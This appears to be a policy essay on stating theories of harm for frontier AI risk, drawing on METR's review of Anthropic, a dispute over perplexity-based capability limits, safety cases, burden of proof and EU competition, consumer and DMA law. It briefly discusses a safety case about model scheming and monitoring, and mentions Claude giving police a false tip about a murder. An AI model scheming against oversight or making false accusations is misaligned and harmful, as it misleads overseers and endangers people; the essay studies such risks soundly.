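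In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided the same month that it had met the threshold, but its stated reasons don't make clear whether METR's criticism influenced the decision.

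The public could check less of this review than of the earlier ones. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to say where redactions mattered, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

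AP (2026) reported METR's headline finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team thought a doubling was likely but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can see how much the estimate depends on the assumptions, but not all the evidence that led METR to settle on about two.

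Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anyone can check a review that uses only what the developer is willing to publish, but it may miss the most important facts. A reviewer with access to the company's secrets can find those facts, but the public then has to take the reviewer's word for them.

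### The dispute over capability limits

An argument between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small test of whether precise wording makes a claim easier to contest. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on how capable AI models may become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

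Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next.

The typical probability is a geometric mean over a large amount of text. If it is one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing between ten equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 5. Researchers also use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

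OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Loss measures only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead.

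Lorica (2026) illustrates the objection in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A limit based only on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

People without a laboratory could join in too. Two days before Kaplan's reply, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concluded that a perplexity limit would be useful but worse than some alternatives. It pointed out that Pachocki had himself named four problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the advances that the measure leaves out. Listing these defeaters probably sped up the discussion, since critics could go straight to how serious each one was.

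Larsen and colleagues also think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete measure. That seems right, but a concrete measure can still be the wrong one. People might agree that a model was within the limit and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

The rest of the proposal was much harder to dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where the limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Critics can object that this is vague, but they cannot show that a particular model has passed the limit.

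The dispute is only modest evidence that precise wording makes arguments easier to contest. It was about a policy, not whether a particular system would cause harm, and rival companies have many other reasons to answer each other quickly. OpenAI had also published its loss figures, which developers rarely do, so its critics had data as well as a clear claim.

### Does the format matter more than access?

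The February exchange between Anthropic and METR suggests that a common format and better access would catch different mistakes. A critic could have noticed from the published report alone that AI might speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. Anthropic might have noticed this itself if it had had to set out the harm step by step. But no format would have revealed that one employee had not answered the question.

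The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case shows how a set format could help reviewers who have almost no access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that, besides finding no definition of severe harm, the reviewers could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to release the model. It was also unclear whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant use by some of DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A form with fields for the decision the case informed and the model's internal users would have given reviewers both answers without revealing any secrets.

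The reviewers also spent a lot of time reconstructing material that the developer might already have had, such as an analysis of how the model could cause harm. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. A common format would save this effort and make it easier to compare companies.

Clear commitments can help outsiders even more when they include dates or conditions. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* accuses Anthropic of breaking its own policy, which requires it to discuss how a significantly more capable model affects its latest risk report. The post's evidence comes from Anthropic's own announcements, which suggest that some customers had access to Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026. Whether or not the accusation is right, making it required no special access.

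Anthropic did not have to answer, though. California's attorney general could act on such a complaint if the developer had made the same commitment in the framework it published under SB 53. Developers can keep that framework separate from their voluntary policies, as Anthropic does, and might then be tempted to put their most specific promises in those policies instead.

Access to evidence should arguably come first, because a clear argument with hidden evidence can look more rigorous than it is. A critic may know which step to challenge but be unable to challenge it. Suppose a developer writes that its model gave no meaningful help to novices in a trial of 200, but keeps the data private. Outsiders could see from the format that the trial is the crucial evidence, but they couldn't find out whether 50 of the novices dropped out.

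*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting outside evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as staff who do similar work. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control except for narrowly defined redactions. Developers would have to publish their planned responses and report on progress. This matters because developers can still ignore a reviewer who has excellent access.

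*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators. Until such a law exists, a company that has invited evaluators in can ask them to leave.

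Giving independent reviewers access would probably do more good than adopting a standard format. METR found serious problems in a report that followed no standard format, and even a perfect format would not have let the public check the redacted evidence in November. But a format takes little effort to adopt, and it makes limited access more useful. A theory of harm fails if any necessary step fails, so a reviewer who knows the steps can ask for the evidence on the weakest one without needing to see everything the company has.

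### Secrets and dangerous details

Developers have two good reasons for secrecy, and they call for different solutions. First, a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors, and Anthropic argues that it could also speed up AI development everywhere. Second, some details would help people cause harm, such as which steps in making a pathogen a model explains best.

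Competition cases often involve commercial secrets. Some use a confidentiality ring, in which named lawyers and economists can study a company's data but cannot pass it on to their clients. AI reviewers could work under similar rules. Many commercial secrets also lose their value quickly, so a developer could publish the evidence a year later. Outsiders could then at least check whether the reviewers had judged it fairly.

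Dangerous details may stay dangerous for decades, so delaying their publication is less useful. But critics often don't need them. A developer could publish that novices completed 12% of a set of laboratory tasks with its model and 10% without it, with 150 people in each group. It could also publish that it would have withdrawn its safety claim at 20%. Outsiders could then dispute the size of the trial or the choice of 20%. A few experts with security clearance would have to judge whether the tasks were the right ones.

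The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. SB 53 already requires part of the first step, since developers have to describe their redactions. Saying just that a redacted paragraph contains trade secrets is much less useful than saying that it contains the only evidence for a particular claim.

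Secrecy also varies a lot with the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which is what its competitors would most like to know.

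At present, the developer also usually chooses the trusted reviewers and decides which redactions are justified. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should next time. In a competition case, a company that wants to withhold something from the other side may have to justify that to a judge.

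## What would a duty to state a theory of harm miss?

If regulators acted on an AI risk only after somebody had stated a theory of harm, they would miss any danger nobody had thought of. They might also leave outsiders to prove things that only the developer knows, and ignore disasters that are possible but unlikely. All of these problems have partial remedies. EU law offers some experience with and without theories of harm. Scholars have tried to bring them into consumer law, while the Digital Markets Act mostly does without them.

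### Harms nobody has described

A merger review covers only the theories of harm that the authority thinks of. If nobody works out how a merger could hurt customers, it goes ahead. A safety case, however, is supposed to cover the whole system, so the developer has to argue that its list of dangers is complete.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that competition authorities have let AI deals through because no accepted theory of harm fits them. In these deals, large companies invest in AI start-ups, or hire their staff, without formally buying them. The essay says cases fail for this reason even when an authority finds grounds to investigate. Authorities look for a large share of an existing market, whereas the essay warns that companies with enormous amounts of chips, computing power and data will use them to take over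 markets that barely exist yet.

The essay's examples only partly support this. In 2024 the CMA closed its reviews of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with Mistral without assessing harm, because neither partnership met the legal conditions for a merger investigation. Anthropic's UK turnover, for instance, was no more than £70 million, and Amazon and Anthropic together did not supply 25% of any product or service in the UK.

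The CMA did reach that question when Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million and hired key staff, including two founders. It accepted that this could amount to a merger, but found no material loss of competition in chatbots or in the models behind them. The CMA had a theory of harm and rejected it, though the institute would say it was the wrong theory.

The institute proposes a new theory of harm: large companies harm competition when they pool their assets to occupy new markets before anyone else can. It doesn't think authorities should need an economic model of a narrow mechanism to prove this. But almost any big investment by Microsoft or Amazon would fit the description, including one that gave customers a better product at a lower price. The theory would catch more harms because hardly any evidence could count against it. It would be more useful if it included a prediction,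 for example that start-ups that take such investments will launch fewer products that compete with their investor's than similar start-ups that don't.

Safety cases have a version of the same gap, but critics can at least challenge the developer's claim that its list is complete. An inability argument can also rule out some dangers without listing them. A model that can barely write a working program is unlikely to carry out any sophisticated cyberattack, including kinds that nobody has invented. Developers can no longer make that argument for the leading models of 2026.

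A regulator could therefore ask for a completeness claim alongside the theories of harm and measure its accuracy. Whenever an AI system caused an incident, investigators would check whether an existing theory had described it. If 30 of 40 incidents in a year fitted a theory, the other quarter would have come from routes that nobody had written down. Claude's false tip to the police about a murder would probably have fallen into this second group. A high share of such incidents would be a good reason to require broader testing before release. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, which may arise quite differently from small incidents.

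### Moving the burden to the critic

If critics have to prove a theory of harm before anyone acts on it, a developer that knows far more about its model than they do can prevent action by withholding information.

If a new model might help novices make a dangerous pathogen, but the only trial so far was too small to show whether it does, the outcome depends on who has to prove what.

| Rule | What happens after the inconclusive trial | Main weakness |
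|---|---|---|
| The authority has to prove harm | The model stays on sale | The developer holds most of the evidence and may gain from leaving questions open |
| The developer has to prove safety | The developer withdraws or restricts the model | Nobody can rule out every danger, and the developer chooses which ones to discuss |
| Anyone can put forward a plausible theory of harm, and the developer has to answer it | The developer runs a better trial, adds safeguards or withdraws the model | Somebody has to judge which theories are plausible and which answers are good enough |

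Competition authorities and the EU's AI Office can bear the burden of proving harm because they can demand a company's documents, which a university researcher cannot do. Making the developer prove safety puts the burden on the party that has the facts, but it is not obvious when the developer has proved enough.

Under the rule in the last row, a critic has to show that there is a serious question, and the developer then has to answer it. European discrimination law splits the burden in a similar way. Once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, so the employee does not have to prove what the employer was thinking.

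The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, also has a rule like this. The Commission can presume that a company above certain size thresholds falls under the Act, and the company can try to rebut this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". ICLE, a critic of the Act, complains that the Commission applies uneven standards of evidence when deciding which services the Act covers. AI developers would probably make the same complaint about whoever judged their answers.

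Competitors or campaigners might also flood a developer with flimsy theories. An entry test could exclude most of these by requiring each theory to include at least a mechanism, a counterfactual and a result that would refute it. For example, the test would exclude "This model could end civilisation" but admit "With this model, biology students will complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as they do with a search engine".

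The cost of answering the remaining theories would probably not be prohibitive. If 50 theories passed the test and each took two people two weeks to answer, the total would be 200 weeks of work, or about four years for one person. A company that spends billions on computing power can afford that. A small start-up might not be able to, so the duty could apply only to large developers.

The split burden doesn't help with a danger that outsiders have no way of suspecting. If a company has an unreleased model with a new ability, nobody outside the company can write a theory of harm about that ability. Critics would still need the developer to disclose what its models can do, or a team with access to the models to write an opposing risk case.

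### A 5% chance of disaster

The "more likely than not" standard that the CMA uses in its in-depth merger investigations would give absurd results for catastrophes. An authority applying it could stop a model with a 60% chance of killing 100 people but would have to allow one with a 5% chance of killing a million. The expected deaths are 60 for the first model and 50,000 for the second.

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A decision-maker who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible should block a release when

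chance of harm > cost of wrongly blocking ÷ (cost of wrongly blocking + cost of wrongly allowing).

The threshold is 50% if both mistakes would do equal harm, as is roughly true for an ordinary price rise. It falls to 1% if wrongly allowing a release would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it.

The United States has tried a lower standard in merger law. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the Supreme Court later held that Congress was concerned "with probabilities, not certainties". *Synthetic futures and competition law* describes how the authorities used this idea, known as the incipiency doctrine, in the 1960s to block even mergers that increased concentration only moderately. The doctrine lost favour from the late 1970s, when the Chicago School of economists and lawyers persuaded officials to concentrate on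 prices and output. A low standard can evidently lose support if people come to think it stops too many harmless deals.

The law could instead keep the "more likely than not" standard but change what the authority has to prove. The authority would have to show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe probably exceeds a set limit, such as 1 in 1,000. A model with a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would be at 50 times the limit, so the authority could act even though a catastrophe was unlikely.

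This works if people roughly agree about the risk, but it can fail if they disagree about how the model behaves. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the safeguards work, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that they do not, in which case it is 5%. The authority cannot show that the risk probably exceeds 1 in 1,000, because it probably doesn't. But the average risk is

0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 2%,

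which is 20 times the limit. The law should therefore apply the limit to the average across all the plausible explanations, not to the likeliest one.

Even then, a lot would depend on numbers that nobody can check directly. In this example, a 2% chance that the safeguards fail would put the average just over the limit. One respected pessimist might therefore be able to block a release, unless the developer had evidence that made the pessimist's explanation less likely. A theory of harm would help by identifying which test could provide that evidence.

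The authority would also need somebody to choose the limit. That choice is as much political as technical, because it depends on how much people value the benefits of AI and how much danger they will accept in return.

### Theories without tested models

A theory of harm for an AI system could have all the right parts and still consist largely of guesses, because AI researchers have no accepted formula for estimating the number of attacks from a model's test scores. Competition authorities, by contrast, can use methods that economists have worked on for decades to assess whether a firm would gain by shutting out a rival.

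Economists had to start from a similar position when shops began to use software to set prices. The fear was that the programs would learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. *Synthetic futures and competition law*, by the legal scholar Ioannis Lianos, traces how the evidence developed:

- In 2015 Bruno Salcedo published a theoretical model in which pricing algorithms always ended up with monopoly-like profits under certain conditions. One was that each firm could decode its rival's algorithm.
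- Emilio Calvano and colleagues then ran computer simulations in which self-learning algorithms consistently came to charge more than competitive prices, without communicating. Timo Klein noted that many results of this kind did not hold up when the payoffs changed slightly.
- Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and concluded that widespread use of pricing algorithms could make collusion easier. In 2023 they still described the research as being at a very early stage.

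The work took most of a decade and left much in dispute. AI risk researchers could also move from theory to simulation to real data, and some have started to do so for cyberattacks. But AI models change so quickly that a result could be out of date before anyone confirmed it.

Lianos argues that competition authorities should sometimes act before such evidence exists. He distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for estimating the probabilities, and ignorance, where they don't know the outcomes either. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is suited only to risk.

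For the other situations he recommends precaution in proportion to the threat. If regulators can tell which kinds of cases are more dangerous but not how likely the harm is, they could reverse the burden of proof for those cases and introduce measures gradually as they learn more. If there is no evidence in advance and the harm would be impossible or very costly to contain, they could go as far as a ban. He also thinks precaution describes competition authorities' current approach to AI better than the official language of costs and benefits does.

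His argument is about harm to competition and leaves existential threats aside, though he says they may also call for precaution. The case for precaution seems stronger for existential threats, since an authority can break up a monopoly later but cannot undo a pandemic.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis. It would require action on speculative evidence, even at a high cost, and the action may be dangerous too. For example, delaying an AI model that would have helped find a new drug could lead to deaths. Lianos replies that regulators can count lost benefits as harms and compare them with the harms they want to prevent. That avoids the paralysis, but it brings back much of the cost-benefit analysis that precaution was supposed to replace.

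Regulators who take a precautionary approach still need a theory of harm. They usually need credible evidence of a threat before they act, so somebody has to describe the threat. The precautionary approach changes how much evidence they need and who has to supply it. If they banned a technology without any theory of harm, its developer would not know what experiment could get the ban lifted.

### An attempt in consumer law

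EU consumer law covers areas such as misleading advertising and unfair contracts. In 2016 and 2017, the European Commission reviewed whether it was still fit for purpose. Esposito and Sibony (*In Search of the Theory of Harm in EU Consumer Law*, 2019) looked for a theory of harm in the review's more than 4,000 pages of documents and did not find one.

They were looking for a definition of harm and a set of accepted explanations for how it happens, one of which an authority can then apply to the facts of a case. Competition law has both. In the consumer law review, the Commission mostly treated people as harmed when a trader had broken the existing rules. Under that definition, a legal practice cannot be harmful, so the review could hardly have found a gap in the law. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted only breaches of its own usage policy as harm.

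Officials measured harm even without a theory of it. A study that the Commission relied on estimated that consumers in six markets lost between €20.3 billion and €58.4 billion in 2015, after any compensation. But officials cannot tell from a total like that what caused the losses or which practices to tackle first.

Esposito and Sibony argue that a theory of harm would help lawmakers update the rules for online selling and help authorities set priorities. It would also help justify decisions in court, which was becoming more important because maximum fines were about to rise.

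They thought the best available attempt was one by Siciliani, Riefa and Gamper, who had described four typical ways for consumers to come to harm:

- **Scam:** only dishonest traders and naive customers are left in the market, as in a pyramid scheme.
- **Lemon:** buyers cannot judge quality, so sellers of good used cars cannot get a fair price and leave the market.
- **Shock:** traders hide unfair terms in the small print, though careful customers give the others some protection.
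- **Subsidy:** careful customers may benefit from what naive customers overpay.

Esposito and Sibony tried these out on a political dispute about famous food brands that allegedly sold lower-quality products, such as fish fingers with less fish, in the same packaging in eastern Europe. They found elements of both a scam and a subsidy. This gives an investigator specific things to check, such as whether western customers were benefiting at the expense of eastern ones.

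AI researchers could use a similar set of standard mechanisms, such as an attack requiring fewer resources or a model getting around a restriction. Critics would not have to start from nothing each time, and reviewers could ask which mechanisms a developer had left out.

The experience in consumer law doesn't show whether the method works there, because the Commission had not adopted it. The version that Esposito and Sibony published in 2021 reached the same conclusion about the review. The Commission likely had less reason to adopt the method partly because national authorities enforce EU consumer law, so it rarely has to defend consumer cases in the EU's courts, unlike competition cases. The Commission does enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models and may have to defend its fines in court, so it would have more reason to develop theories of harm for AI than it had for consumer law.

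### Rules that need no theory of harm

The Digital Markets Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It gives the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, a fixed list of duties. For example, Google may not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies. The Commission can punish a breach without showing that it harmed anyone.

According to *The Metrics of the DMA's Success* (2025), the reasoning behind the Act was that competition cases against digital companies took too long, partly because authorities had to build complex theories of harm for new kinds of conduct. The European Commission's first review of the Act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), argues that achieving the same results case by case would have cost more and taken much longer, if it had been possible at all.

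The Google Search case is a rough test of this. The European Commission opened proceedings in March 2024 and ended them in July 2026 with a finding that Google had favoured its own services (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, argued there was no evidence of harm. The Commission answered that its assessment did not depend on the effects of Google's conduct.

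The case took 28 months. An earlier competition case about Google favouring its own shopping service took the Commission from November 2010 to June 2017, more than four years longer. Not having to prove harm probably explains some of the difference, but the Commission had also learned a lot from the earlier case. Even 28 months would be slow for AI, since a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

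By April 2026 the Digital Markets Act covered 23 services from seven companies. The Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases and issued fines in two of them, against Apple and Meta. In July it fined Google €890 million for its conduct in search and for restrictions on its app store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*).

The European Commission reports that smaller browsers have gained users, that more than 40 companies have used the new tools for transferring people's data, and that other messaging services can now connect to WhatsApp. It also accepts that the Act has not reached its full potential. BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) concludes that six of the seven gatekeepers probably still break the rules far too often. Even supporters of the Google decision, including railway, airline and hospitality associations, said in CER's *Joint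 Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved.

Alphabet claims that the Act has done damage, and says in its *DMA Public Consultation* (2025) that hotels, travel services and restaurants have lost up to 30% of their online traffic since the duties took effect. Alphabet has an interest in saying so, and some of that traffic may have gone to other businesses.

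It is hard to say who is right, because the Commission does not have to measure effects to enforce the Act. Most of the benefits in its review are new options for users and businesses, with no estimate of how much better off they are. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, says that hotels' freedom to undercut Booking.com has led to lower prices, but gives no figure. The lack of a theory of harm makes the Act easier to enforce, but it also makes it harder to find out whether a particular duty is worth keeping.

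Fixed duties also leave room for argument. One such duty requires Google to let other companies' AI assistants work with Android phones, and the Commission had to spell out what that meant. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft covered 13 features. The final version covers 12, and for five of those Google can require certification under its own scheme. A duty for AI developers to have "adequate safeguards" would leave at least as much to argue about.

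The Act also drew many of its duties from earlier competition cases, so authorities had already worked out and tested the theories of harm behind them. AI regulators mostly lack this advantage. If they wrote a long list of duties today, they would have much less evidence about which ones prevent harm, and some could be expensive and useless.

A few duties make sense without a specific theory of harm. If developers have to keep records of what their AI agents do and report serious incidents, investigators can trace a harm that nobody predicted.
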